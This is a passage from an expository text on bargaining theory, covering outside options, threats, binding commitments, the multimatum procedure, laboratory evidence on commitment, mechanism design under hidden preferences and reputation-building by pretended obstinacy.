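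A result by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton covers agents with linear utility and the same discount factor δ, who can leave after refusing an offer. With δ = 0.9 and nothing to gain by leaving, agent 1 gets 0.526 when it proposes and 0.474 when it responds. If agent 1 can get 0.4 by leaving, agent 2 can ignore the threat, because agent 1 would do better by staying. If agent 1 can get 0.6 by leaving, agent 2 has to offer at least 0.6 to stop it. Agent 2 can then expect only 0.4 in the next period, so agent 1 opens with x = 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. As the time between offers shrinks, agent 1's share falls toward 0.6, the amount it could get by leaving.

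In the house sale from the first section, Aruna could gain £3,000 elsewhere and Mohan £7,000. These alternatives moved the price because a change in the market could end the talks and force Aruna and Mohan to take them. If the talks could end only when one of them chose to leave, neither would, because each would gain about £10,000 from the sale, and the price would stay near £60,000.

This result depends on the bargaining rules. Shaked found that there are several equilibria if an agent can leave after the other side refuses its offer, instead of after refusing an offer itself. The agent can then present an offer as final, and in some of these equilibria the other side believes it. Binmore and colleagues find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

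### Choosing threats before the talks

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases where the agents can make threats. He began with a game in which both agents make a final demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get their disagreement utilities. Any efficient division is an equilibrium of this game, as in the slips of paper example in the first section.

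Nash narrowed the choice by making the agents slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Suppose two agents with linear utility demand 0.7 and 0.3, and failure is worth 0 to each. A small increase in either demand raises the risk of failure by the same amount, but agent 1 has 0.7 to lose and agent 2 only 0.3. At least one of them will want to change its demand unless both have the same amount to lose. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria with some chance of agreement converge to the agreement that the product rule selects.

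He then added an earlier stage in which each agent chooses what it will do if the demands are incompatible. These threats fix the disagreement point. For linear agents, x = (1 + d1 − d2)/2, so agent 1 wants to maximize d1 − d2 and agent 2 wants to minimize it. Their interests are completely opposed at this stage, even though both want an agreement afterwards.

For example, suppose each agent can threaten either to walk away or to fight. If both walk away, each gets 0.4. A fight by agent 1 costs it 0.1 and agent 2 0.2. A fight by agent 2 costs it 0.2 and agent 1 0.1. The resulting agreements are:

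| | Agent 2 threatens to walk away | Agent 2 threatens to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 threatens to walk away | x = 0.5 | x = 0.55 |
| Agent 1 threatens to fight | x = 0.55 | x = 0.6 |

Agent 1 threatens to fight, agent 2 threatens to walk away, and they agree on x = 0.55. No fight takes place, but agent 1's ability to fight with little loss to itself has moved the policy. This works only if both agents are committed to carrying out their threats, because if the talks failed, agent 1 would rather walk away than lose 0.1 by fighting, and agent 2 would know it.

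Talks can fail in Rasmusen's own model, though they never do in the equilibria of this example or of Rubinstein's divisible model. Each agent chooses how tough to be, and a tougher agent gets a larger share if the talks succeed but makes failure more likely. In his first example, each agent's share is proportional to its toughness, and the probability of failure is the sum of the two toughness levels divided by 12. The only equilibrium has both agents choose 3, so they split equally if they agree, but the talks fail half the time. When he lets the risk rise more steeply with toughness, the agents still split equally but the probability of failure can come close to zero, so the failure rate can't be inferred from an equal split in successful talks.

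### The multimatum

The agents may also accept a procedure designed to lead to a compromise. Echenique and Núñez, who score a policy by the share of policies an agent likes no better, propose one that they call the multimatum. It has four steps:

1. Agent 1 offers a set of policies.
2. Agent 2 picks a policy from the set, which ends the talks, or rejects the set.
3. If it rejects the set, agent 2 offers a set of its own, at least as large as agent 1's.
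4. Agent 1 must pick a policy from agent 2's set.

Suppose all policies on the line count equally. In equilibrium, agent 1 offers every policy from 0.5 to 1, and agent 2 picks 0.5, the one it likes best. Rejecting the set wouldn't help agent 2, because it would then have to offer a set covering at least half of the line. Even if it offered only the policies from 0 to 0.5, agent 1 would pick 0.5.

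Asking for more would hurt agent 1. If it offered only the policies from 0.6 to 1, agent 2 could reject them and offer those from 0 to 0.4, which cover as much of the line. Agent 1 would then have to settle for 0.4. If agent 1 made a more generous offer, say from 0.4 to 1, agent 2 would pick 0.4. So agent 1 can't do better than the midpoint.

Echenique and Núñez prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a compromise, as they define it, unless the compromise is a local peak of one agent's preferences. Whoever enforces the procedure has to measure the sets but doesn't need to know the agents' preferences, though the agents need to know each other's to work out their best moves.

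An agent can do worse by being more moderate. In another of their cases, adapted to the policy line here, agent 1's favourite moves from 1 to 0.5, and it dislikes departures in either direction equally. The compromise then moves from 0.5 to 1/3, which each agent likes at least as well as two thirds of all policies. If agent 1 had kept its old preferences, the compromise would have stayed at 0.5, its new favourite.

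The next table compares the procedures. For alternating offers, δ is 0.9 for both agents and agent 1 makes the first offer. In the last row, 0.4 is agent 1's disagreement utility under the product and equal-ratio rules, but an outside option under alternating offers.

| Case | Product rule | Equal-ratio rule | Alternating offers | Multimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
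| a1 = 0.5, a2 = 1 | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.369 | 0.5 |
| Both linear, no policies above 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.526 | 0.3 |
| Both linear, 0.4 for agent 1 without a deal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.5 |

The multimatum uses only the agents' rankings, so agent 1's diminishing returns do not worsen its outcome. But the multimatum is the most sensitive to which policies are listed. Removing those above 0.6 moves the outcome to 0.3, so an agent that helps to draw up the list can gain a lot before the talks begin. The procedure also does not allow for an outside option, which Echenique and Núñez leave to future work.

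### Demands that bind

In Rubinstein's model, an agent that has refused an offer remains free to accept a worse one later. Binmore and colleagues build this in because they share Schelling's doubts about how often negotiators can bind themselves. The multimatum avoids the problem of commitment by stipulating that agent 1 must choose from the last set. Nash's agents make their final demands simultaneously, so neither can present the other with a demand that is already fixed.

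If agent 1 could commit before the talks to refusing anything below x = 0.9, agent 2 would have to choose between getting 0.1 and getting nothing. Agent 2 would accept x = 0.9, regardless of its own patience or the shape of agent 1's preferences.

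## Binding oneself to an extreme demand

Being unable to concede can help a negotiator, so intelligence, wealth and self-control aren't always advantages. In one of Schelling's examples, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

### How negotiators tie their own hands

Suppose union officials want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. They can tell their members that the firm could easily pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. If the members believe this, the officials may lose their posts by accepting $1.60, and management faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent.

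A legislature can strengthen its government in tariff talks by fixing the government's position in law. Without such a law, the other side may know that the government would rather concede than break off the talks. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises a 2001 laboratory experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which either side gained by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

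Negotiators can also stake their reputation. Schelling describes national representatives who arrange for critics at home to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession. This tactic works only if the public learns both the opening demand and the final terms. A side with no public of its own may therefore try to keep the talks secret, and both sides may agree on secrecy if they fear a deadlock.

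Public pledges often fail to bind. On 15 May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no possibility that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July he accepted terms that crossed almost all of his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why governments make such pledges when most observers expect them to give way, and suggests the pledges affect where the later compromise falls.

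### Two binding demands at once

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows what the other would accept, whoever first attaches those words to a demand wins. But if they bargain by letter, and a demand binds its author once signed, two letters can cross in the post and leave both sides committed to incompatible demands. An agent known to be out of reach has an advantage, since no letter can arrive in time to deter it from committing to its own demand.

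Vincent Crawford modeled this formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). According to *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012), both agents in the model announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each agent learns its penalty for backing down, and both then decide simultaneously whether to do so. The penalty doesn't depend on how much they concede. If both back down, they get a division that the model fixes in advance.

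For example, let two agents with linear utility each demand a policy worth 0.8 to itself. Backing down turns out to be impossibly costly with probability 0.7 and free otherwise, and two agents who both back down split evenly. An agent that can back down for free compares two options:

- Sticking to its demand brings 0.8 if the other side backs down, which happens 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.24.
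- Backing down brings 0.2 against an opponent that can't move and 0.5 against one that can, so it is worth 0.29.

It therefore backs down. Conflict occurs when neither agent can back down, which has probability 0.49, and each agent expects 0.255 overall. An agent that made no demand would have to give way to the other's demand and take 0.2. If the opponent makes no demand, demanding 0.8 brings 0.8 instead of 0.5. So each agent gains by making the demand whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

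### Why moderate demands disappear

The agents in this example demand 0.8, but Crawford's model does not determine how extreme the demands will be. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, found that a small cost of making a commitment is enough to rule out every moderate demand.

Suppose both agents have linear utility and simultaneously choose whether to stay flexible or give up c units of utility to bind themselves irrevocably to a demand. Two flexible agents split evenly. A flexible agent accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves it. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, neither gets anything.

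An agent that commits to half or less wastes c. If it stayed flexible, it would get half against a flexible opponent and everything a committed opponent hadn't claimed.

So any binding demand an agent might face is for more than half. A demand for 0.7 then clashes with every possible binding demand, just as a demand for everything does, but it gains less from a flexible opponent. With c = 0.05, an agent does better by demanding everything 90 per cent of the time and staying flexible otherwise than by demanding 0.7. Against a flexible opponent, this mixture is worth 0.905, compared with 0.65 for the demand for 0.7. Against an opponent that has committed to demanding everything, the mixture loses 0.045 on average, compared with 0.05. For every other demand between a half and the whole, a similar mixture does better.

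Two choices remain, with these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 stays flexible | Agent 2 demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.95 |
| Agent 1 demands everything | 0.95, 0 | −0.05, −0.05 |

The even split is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain 0.45 by demanding everything. In two of the three equilibria, one agent demands everything and the other gives in. In the third, both agents choose at random.

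Let p be the probability that the opponent demands everything. Staying flexible is worth (1−p)/2, because it brings half if the opponent is flexible too and nothing otherwise. Demanding everything is worth (1−p) − c. An agent is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives

p = 1 − 2c.

With c = 0.05, each agent demands everything with probability 0.9. Conflict then has probability 0.81, one agent takes everything with probability 0.18, and the agents split evenly with probability 0.01. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.05, a tenth of what it would get from an even split. When commitment is easier, both agents do worse. With c = 0.01, conflict has probability 0.96 and each agent's expected payoff is only 0.01.

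Making the compromise more valuable reduces the probability of conflict surprisingly little. If two flexible agents settle on the midpoint and it is worth t to each, the formula becomes p = 1 − c/(1−t). With c = 0.05, raising t from 0.25 (a = 2) to 0.707 (a = 0.5) lowers the probability of conflict only from 0.87 to 0.69.

Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is a strongly unequal relationship, in which one side has authority over the other. But the model doesn't determine which agent gets everything. Two agents in identical positions, with no custom for deciding which should give way, have no obvious way to reach either unequal equilibrium.

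### Commitments that sometimes fail

In the article that they published in 2008, Ellingsen and Miettinen let each attempt at commitment succeed only with probability q. Both agents learn which attempts have succeeded before they settle. With q = 0.9, and leaving out the cost c, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 stays flexible | Agent 2 tries for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 |
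| Agent 1 tries for everything | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.095, 0.095 |

If both agents try to bind themselves, both succeed with probability q² = 0.81 and get nothing. With probability 0.09 agent 1 alone succeeds and gets everything, and with probability 0.01 both fail and split evenly. Agent 1's average payoff is therefore 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.095, less than a fifth of the 0.5 it gets from an even split.

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Trying adds 0.45 to an agent's payoff against a flexible opponent and 0.045 against one that also tries. Each agent therefore tries regardless of what it expects the other to do, as long as the cost c of an attempt is below 0.045, or q(1−q)/2 in general. The unequal equilibria disappear because the opponent's attempt now has a small chance of failing, which gives the agent that was supposed to give in a reason to try.

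Less reliable commitments do less damage. If q = 0.5, conflict has probability 0.25 and each agent expects 0.375 before the cost of trying, compared with 0.495 if q = 0.1.

The result assumes that agents can attempt to commit only before the negotiations, as Miettinen and Perea (2015) point out in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. It also requires failed attempts to be visible. If q = 0.9, and the opponent had also tried to commit and would give way whenever it was free, an agent whose attempt had secretly failed would expect 0.1 from standing firm and only 0.05 from giving way, so it would pretend to be committed.

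### What brings agreement back

If one agent binds itself to an extreme demand first and the other can see that it has, the second gains nothing from a clashing demand, so there is no conflict. But the first agent takes everything, so the outcome is not a compromise.

A different order of events can make compromise possible. In Li (2011), in *Commitment and compromise in bargaining*, the agents announce their demands and only then decide whether to try to commit to them. Both compromise and incompatible commitments are then equilibrium outcomes. In a version with several rounds, compromise is possible if the agents can change their demands quickly and attempts at commitment rarely succeed. (With more than two agents the voting rule matters too, since *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that majority rule prevents such conflict while unanimity leaves it possible.)

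Agents can also avoid conflict if both know in advance the penalty for backing down. In a 1996 model by Muthoo, an agent that accepts less than it demanded incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. If the demands clash, the product rule selects the settlement, taking these penalties into account. According to Dutta's thesis, this model has a single efficient outcome, and an agent's share grows with its own penalty for conceding.

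Dutta replaced the product rule with a simple choice. After incompatible demands, each agent either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has left it, and if both stick they get nothing. Agent i pays k_i for each unit that it concedes. In the linear version with pure strategies, where agents don't randomise, they always agree, and agent 1's share lies between

k1/(1 + k1 + k2) and (1 + k1)/(1 + k1 + k2).

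When k1 = k2 = 1, agent 1's share must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, because an agent left with too little can easily commit to demanding more. Suppose agent 1 demands 0.8 and agent 2 demands 0.2. If agent 2 raised its demand to 0.45, one of them would have to concede 0.25 to reach a deal, and would lose another 0.25 as a penalty for backing down. Agent 2 would be left with 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so it would prefer no deal. Agent 1 would still have 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3, so it would give way.

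This doesn't work against a demand of 0.6. Agent 2 would have to demand more than 0.8 before it preferred no deal to backing down, and at that point agent 1 would refuse to back down too.

The range narrows as backing down becomes more expensive:

| Cost per unit conceded (k1, k2) | Range of agent 1's share |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| 4, 4 | 0.444 to 0.556 |
| 49, 49 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
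| 2, 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 8, 4 | 0.615 to 0.692 |

If the penalty for backing down is close to zero, nearly any division can be an equilibrium. If it is large, the two agents' penalties determine the division, and an agent whose penalty for conceding is twice its opponent's gets about two thirds. As the penalties grow, the division approaches a solution that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which divides the gains from agreement in a fixed ratio. On the policy line, where each agent can gain at most 1, equal penalties lead to the same policy as the equal-ratio rule that Kalai devised with Smorodinsky.

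*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets the agents make new demands in the next period if both have stuck to the old ones. An agent that expects to concede does better to ask for less from the start and avoid the loss from conceding. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody concedes, and each period ends in either exactly compatible demands or a standoff. Some equilibria involve delay, and some of these begin with extreme demands that soften over time. But if the agents would renegotiate any plan that wastes time, they agree at once. The limit is again Kalai's solution, but the ratio now also depends on patience.

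These results are consistent with Ellingsen and Miettinen's. Dutta's agents must each name a demand without waiting to see the other's. He also considers only equilibria in which agents don't choose demands at random, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen's conflict, when commitments are certain to hold, arises because both agents randomise. Known costs remove uncertainty about whether a commitment will hold, but an agent may still not know what the other side will demand.

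Commitments that rarely hold, like the Greek red lines, also do little harm. In Tatur's model, an agent that tries to commit is actually committed only with a small probability ε, and its opponent can't tell whether it is. An uncommitted agent can insist on its proposal or compromise. If both agents compromise, they settle on an outcome between the two proposals.

A free agent is tempted to insist, as in the example of Crawford's model. Suppose two linear agents each demand more than a half, by the same amount, and would meet in the middle. They can both be willing to compromise only if the excess is at most ε/2. With ε = 0.1, neither can demand more than 0.55, and the probability of conflict is only 1 per cent. Tatur proves that as ε shrinks, all equilibria approach the agreement that the product rule selects, provided that the agents are equally likely to be committed and equally good at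 haggling. If agent 1 is three times as likely to be committed as agent 2, linear agents end up near x = 0.75.

In the 2015 wage talks in Baden-Württemberg, for example, the German union IG Metall demanded a rise of 5.5 per cent, the employers offered 2.2 per cent, and they settled on 3.4 per cent.

### An experiment with binding demands

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments that cost nothing and always hold. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs of them divide 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. One student was the proposer and the other the responder. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so agreement was worth 10 euros to the pair. The students kept their roles for 16 rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Each of the three treatments had 96 participants:

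- In the plain ultimatum game, the proposer made a single offer while the responder secretly set the lowest offer it would accept.
- In the responder-commitment game, the responder first committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer.
- In the game with commitment on both sides, both committed to minimums at the same time, and the proposer then made an offer.

If both players are selfish and know it, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the plain game, because the responder has no reason to refuse any offer. A responder that can commit should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer the 2 euros it would get anyway. When both can commit, many outcomes are equilibria. But the proposer never gains from committing, since it can wait and offer exactly what the responder has demanded. If proposers reason this way, responders should again get 10 euros.

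No responder committed to 10 euros. By the later rounds, about 80 per cent of responders' commitments in the responder-commitment game were for 5 or 6 euros, as were almost all commitments by either side when both could commit. In the plain game, about 80 per cent of experienced proposers kept more than half for themselves.

The final-round estimates of the average payoffs are:

| | Selfish prediction (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoff in euros (proposer, responder) |
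|---|---|---|
| Plain ultimatum game | 12, 0 | 5.91, 3.63 |
| Responder commits | 2, 10 | 5.73, 5.94 |
| Both commit | 2, 10 | 6.12, 6.05 |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 12 euros because the figures come from a fitted statistical model. Responders gained more than 2 euros from being able to commit, and proposers' payoffs hardly changed. The extra money came almost entirely from fewer failures. By the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the plain game if the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely if both could. Efficiency in the late rounds of both commitment games was close to 100 per cent. Outcomes in the plain game didn't improve with experience, and the estimates suggest that about a quarter of its late rounds still ended in rejection.

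Part of the reason may be that the proposer had to guess what the responder would accept in the plain game, but can see from a visible commitment what it has to offer. This doesn't explain why the commitments were so moderate.

### Fairness, mistakes or reciprocity

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations, including a dislike of unequal payoffs and random mistakes. The dislike can explain the rejections in the plain game. But it alone doesn't explain why a responder that commits first asks for so much less than a proposer in the plain game, since the two have almost the same incentives. Random mistakes, if costly ones are rarer, could explain the responders' moderation, but they don't explain why proposers committed to half when waiting would have been at least as good.

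Chlaß and Miettinen find reciprocity more convincing. In their model, a player whose opponent has left it no chance of getting 6 euros becomes spiteful and counts each euro the opponent gets as a loss of θ euros. With θ = 2/3, a responder in the plain game accepts any offer of at least 4 euros, while a proposer prefers an impasse if the responder has committed to more than 6. So the proposer can keep 8 euros in the plain game, but the responder can safely demand only 6 in the commitment game.

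That difference depends on the 2 euros that only the proposer gets after an impasse. If an impasse left both with nothing, either side could claim 7.20 euros under the same formula, and the two games would be mirror images again. An experiment with equal impasse payoffs would be a good test of this explanation.

The other explanation they favour is a concern for equal opportunity, meaning that people care how many real choices each side has. A moral-judgment test provides modest support for it. In the plain game, responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights set higher minimums. But proposers who relied on such arguments initially kept more for themselves, an effect that weakened with experience and reversed only in the last rounds.

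### Agents without fairness motives

The even division would probably not occur among purely selfish agents. A selfish proposer accepts any commitment up to 10 euros, so responders would learn to ask for more. Proposers can see the demand and adjust their offers, so the two sides would still agree, and the responder-commitment game should remain highly efficient.

A selfish agent among fair-minded ones has reason to be moderate, and might settle for half without caring about fairness. For example, a responder that raises its demand from 6 euros to 7 gains only if proposers accept 7 at least 86 per cent as often as they accept 6.

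When both sides can commit, the even split remains an equilibrium for selfish agents too, since neither side gains by being the only one to move away from it. But it is fragile, because a proposer loses nothing by waiting, and once proposers wait, responders gain by demanding more.

The experiment also doesn't test the game in which Ellingsen and Miettinen expect the most conflict. In that game, two agents who stay flexible split evenly, so each can gain by committing, whereas the proposer in Jena could always wait safely. Selfish agents that follow the incentives in that game would still clash with probability q². Software agents that can commit almost instantly might also race to commit first.

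Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong in which responders chose their own penalty for backing down. Proposers could see the penalty and conceded more when the commitment was credible, but many responders chose a penalty too low to bind them fully. In most negotiations the other side has to guess the penalty, so an agent that could easily back down can act as if it couldn't.

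## Hidden preferences and pretended stubbornness

An agent can pretend that it is unable to concede, and it can also hide how much it values the middle. If these values are hidden, the agents lose almost nothing when an arbitrator can impose a well-designed rule on them, but noticeably more when they may refuse it. Doubt about whether the other side will ever concede can destroy half the surplus, even when nearly all agents would eventually concede.

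### Lying about the middle

Suppose each member of the couple choosing a restaurant has a middle value t that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that agent knows it. An arbitrator asks both agents for their values and picks the English restaurant (B) if the reports sum to more than 1. Otherwise, the arbitrator gives the agent with the lower report its favourite. An agent with t = 0.7 that reports honestly against an honest opponent has an expected payoff of 0.49. If it claims that t = 0, it gets its favourite every time.

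Replacing that second rule with a fair coin toss removes the reward for complaining most, but agents still lie. An agent with t = 0.3 prefers the toss to B, so it claims 0, while an agent with t = 0.7 prefers B to the toss and claims 1.

Börgers and Postl rule out payments in money, so an agent has to accept a lower chance of its favourite to get a higher chance of the compromise, B. If the other agent reports honestly, raising a report from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of B. An agent with t = 0.7 would give up at most 7 points of its favourite's chance for that, and an agent with t = 0.6 at most 6. (The remaining points come from the chance of the agent's worst option.) To keep both agents honest, the reduction must be between 6 and 7 points. If it is smaller, the agent with t = 0.6 overstates its value for B, and if it is larger, the agent with t = 0.7 understates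 it.

### Why no rule is always right

One scheme gives agent 1 no reason to lie about how much it values B. When the reports sum to less than 1, the scheme gives A, agent 1's favourite, a probability of 1 − t2, and C, agent 2's favourite, a probability of 1 − t1. Agent 1 therefore gets either B, worth t1, or a 1 − t2 chance of its favourite. Its report determines which of these it gets but doesn't change the value of either. Agent 1 prefers B exactly when t1 is above 1 − t2, which is when the two values sum to more than 1 and truthful reports lead to B.

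The probabilities this scheme requires can add up to more than 100 per cent. With t1 = 0.3 and t2 = 0.4, it requires a 60 per cent chance of the Italian restaurant and a 70 per cent chance of the Chinese one. If all values of t are equally likely, the probabilities of the three restaurants add up to 117 per cent on average.

Every honest rule that always makes the best choice needs the same average probabilities. Such a rule always picks B when the sum is above 1, so an agent with t = 1 gets B for certain and has an expected utility of 1. The incentives needed for honesty then determine the expected utility of an agent with any lower t. Börgers and Postl show that the average probabilities add up to more than one. Their proof assumes that the two middle values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

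The impossibility is easier to see when one agent's utility counts for more than the other's. If agent 1 has the larger weight, the best rule never picks C, agent 2's favourite, so agent 2 has no chance of C to give up in exchange for something else.

Money would help, because an agent can't give up more than its entire chance of getting its favourite, while a rich agent can always pay more. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that agents can make the best choice every time if they use payments in money and nobody may refuse to take part.

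### The price of the right to walk away

Börgers and Postl then looked for the best rule among those that give agents no reason to lie. They divided the range of t into 80 equally spaced values and solved for the probabilities by computer. When all values are equally likely, the best rule is nearly the ideal one. It picks B when the sum is above 1, except when one agent's t is below roughly 0.08. Total welfare is about 0.015 per cent lower than if the arbitrator knew each agent's t. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of t, and the loss was below 0.025 per cent for all of them. With unequal weights, the loss can reach about 5 per cent.

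The loss is much larger if each agent may opt out and insist on a fair toss between the extremes. This case corresponds to a well-known problem in economics, that of funding a public good, such as a bridge, when people may refuse to contribute. The best rule then picks B only if the two values sum to more than 1.25, and welfare falls by 2.23 per cent.

Even that figure understates how serious the loss is, because any choice between the extremes already yields a total of 1, and a perfect rule for choosing the compromise raises the average only to 1.167. The last column of the table gives the loss as a share of this 0.167 gain.

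| Situation | When the best rule picks B | Loss of total welfare | Loss of the gain from compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in money, nobody may refuse | Sum above 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No money, nobody may refuse | Sum above 1, unless either t is below about 0.08 | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Either agent may insist on a fair toss | Sum above 1.25 | 2.23% | 15.6% |

The right to walk away is a severe constraint because, without it, the arbitrator could skip B where B adds little. When agent 1's t is 0.05, for example, B beats the toss by at most 0.05 in total, so skipping it does little harm. But an agent with t = 1 then no longer gets B for certain, which lowers the payoff the rule must give that agent and, through the prices, everyone else. Börgers and Postl solve a simple rule of this kind exactly, with a cut-off of 0.087. Under that rule, an agent with t = 0 expects only 0.42.

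Such an agent would rather toss a coin, as would any agent with t below about 0.41. If these agents are allowed to insist on the toss, the arbitrator has to promise them at least 0.5 and make up for it by refusing the compromise whenever the sum is between 1 and 1.25. The nearly perfect rule therefore works only if someone can impose it on agents who already know they dislike the compromise. Holmstrom and Myerson's vote on a decision rule raises the same difficulty.

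Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the classic result in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, either may refuse to trade, and nobody outside subsidises the deal. If their possible limits overlap, no rule can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. In the house sale, suppose that Aruna's and Mohan's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100,000. Under the best available rule, the house changes hands only if Mohan's limit exceeds Aruna's by at least £25,000. This is equivalent to the condition that t1 and t2 sum to more than 1.25, if t1 is Mohan's limit and 1 − t2 is Aruna's, both in units of £100,000. With Mohan's actual limit of £70,000 and Aruna's of £50,000, they would not trade, losing a surplus of £20,000.

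### Linking many decisions

An agent that faces many similar decisions can't plausibly claim to hate the compromise every time. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein used this to limit exaggeration in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). The agents can agree that each agent must report each preference as often as the known distribution of preferences implies. An agent that exaggerates on one occasion then has to understate its case on another.

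Suppose the couple has 90 dinners ahead. Each evening, each agent's t is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 with equal probability. Both agents report a t, and they pick B if the reports sum to more than 1 and toss a fair coin otherwise. On a single evening, an agent with t = 0.4 gains by claiming 0.2. The false report replaces B with the toss whenever its partner reports 0.7, and raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.033.

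Now suppose each agent must use each of the three numbers exactly 30 times. If an agent claims 0.2 on an evening when the truth is 0.4, it must claim 0.4 on an evening when the truth is 0.2. The second lie loses it 0.1, three times what it gained from the first, so it reports as truthfully as its quota allows. It may still have to misreport a few times, for example if the truth is 0.4 on 33 evenings, but the share of evenings with forced misreports shrinks as the number of dinners grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from hidden preferences becomes negligible in the limit.

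This works only if both agents know the distribution and the evenings are independent. An agent that disliked English food more than people usually do would have to understate its dislike on many evenings.

Negotiators can also benefit from handling several issues together without any quota. In a laboratory experiment by Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022), bargainers often traded the efficient set of issues although they lacked information about individual ones, but this depended on being able to make deals on bundles of issues. More information raised agreement rates when there was little to gain, but could backfire when there was a lot to gain, because bargainers took more risks and differed more over what was fair.

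### Imitating an agent that never concedes

A few agents may be obstinate types, which insist on a fixed demand whatever the consequences. Any other agent can pretend to be obstinate without making a binding commitment, by refusing to give way for as long as that seems worthwhile.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analyzed bargaining in which rational agents can pretend to be obstinate. In the simplest version, two agents with linear utility each demand a share α of more than half. Each agent is obstinate with a small probability z. Otherwise it is rational and can concede at any moment, which gives it 1 − α and its opponent α. Rational agents discount the future at the same rate r. Levin (2006), in teaching notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to quit loses.

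Let λ be the rate at which the opponent concedes. By waiting a short time dt, a rational agent has a chance λdt of getting α instead of 1 − α, which is a gain of 2α − 1. It also delays its own fallback of 1 − α, which costs it r(1 − α)dt. If waiting were clearly better, it would never concede, and if it were clearly worse, it would concede immediately. In equilibrium, the two are equal:

λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

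For α = 0.75, this gives λ = r/2. With r = 0.1 per month, each agent concedes at a rate of 5 per cent per month, so the first concession comes after about ten months on average.

Since conceding immediately is as good as waiting, a rational agent expects only the 0.25 it would get by conceding. An even split at the start would have given it 0.5. Together the two agents expect 0.5, so delay destroys half of the surplus. In general, it destroys a share of slightly more than 2α − 1. Talks fail permanently only if both agents are obstinate, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when z is 1 per cent.

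Each month without a concession makes an agent look more obstinate, because only rational agents concede. If z is 1 per cent, the opponent's estimate of the probability that the agent is obstinate reaches 10 per cent after 46 months and 100 per cent after 92. At that point no rational agent remains on either side, so concessions stop.

### Who gives way

Both agents must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. If agent 2 were known to be obstinate first, a rational agent 1 would concede at once. Just before then, agent 2 would rather wait for that concession than risk conceding itself, so the balance that keeps both sides waiting would break down.

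Agents that differ would normally build their reputations at different speeds. The slower one has to compensate by conceding immediately with some probability. Suppose agent 2 is obstinate with probability 4 per cent and agent 1 with probability 1 per cent. Agent 1 concedes immediately 75 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, agent 2 raises its estimate of the probability that agent 1 is obstinate from 1 to 4 per cent, and their reputations are equal from then on.

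The table shows how changing one value at a time affects the outcome. The other values stay at α = 0.75, r = 0.1 and z = 1 per cent for both agents.

| Change | Chance that agent 1 concedes at once | Expected payoff if rational (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Agent 2 is obstinate with probability 4% | 75% | 0.25, 0.625 |
| Agent 1 discounts at 0.2 | 90% | 0.25, 0.70 |
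| Agent 1 demands 0.9, agent 2 demands 0.6 | 97% | 0.40, 0.58 |

An impatient agent is at a disadvantage because its opponent has to concede at a higher rate to keep it waiting. Since concession is then expected sooner, a patient opponent that holds out quickly gains a reputation for being obstinate.

A greedy demand is a disadvantage for a similar reason. If conceding would leave agent 2 with only 0.1, it loses little by waiting, so agent 1 needs to concede only rarely to keep agent 2 waiting. Agent 1's refusals are then weak evidence that it is stubborn, and its reputation grows slowly.

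### When obstinate types are very rare

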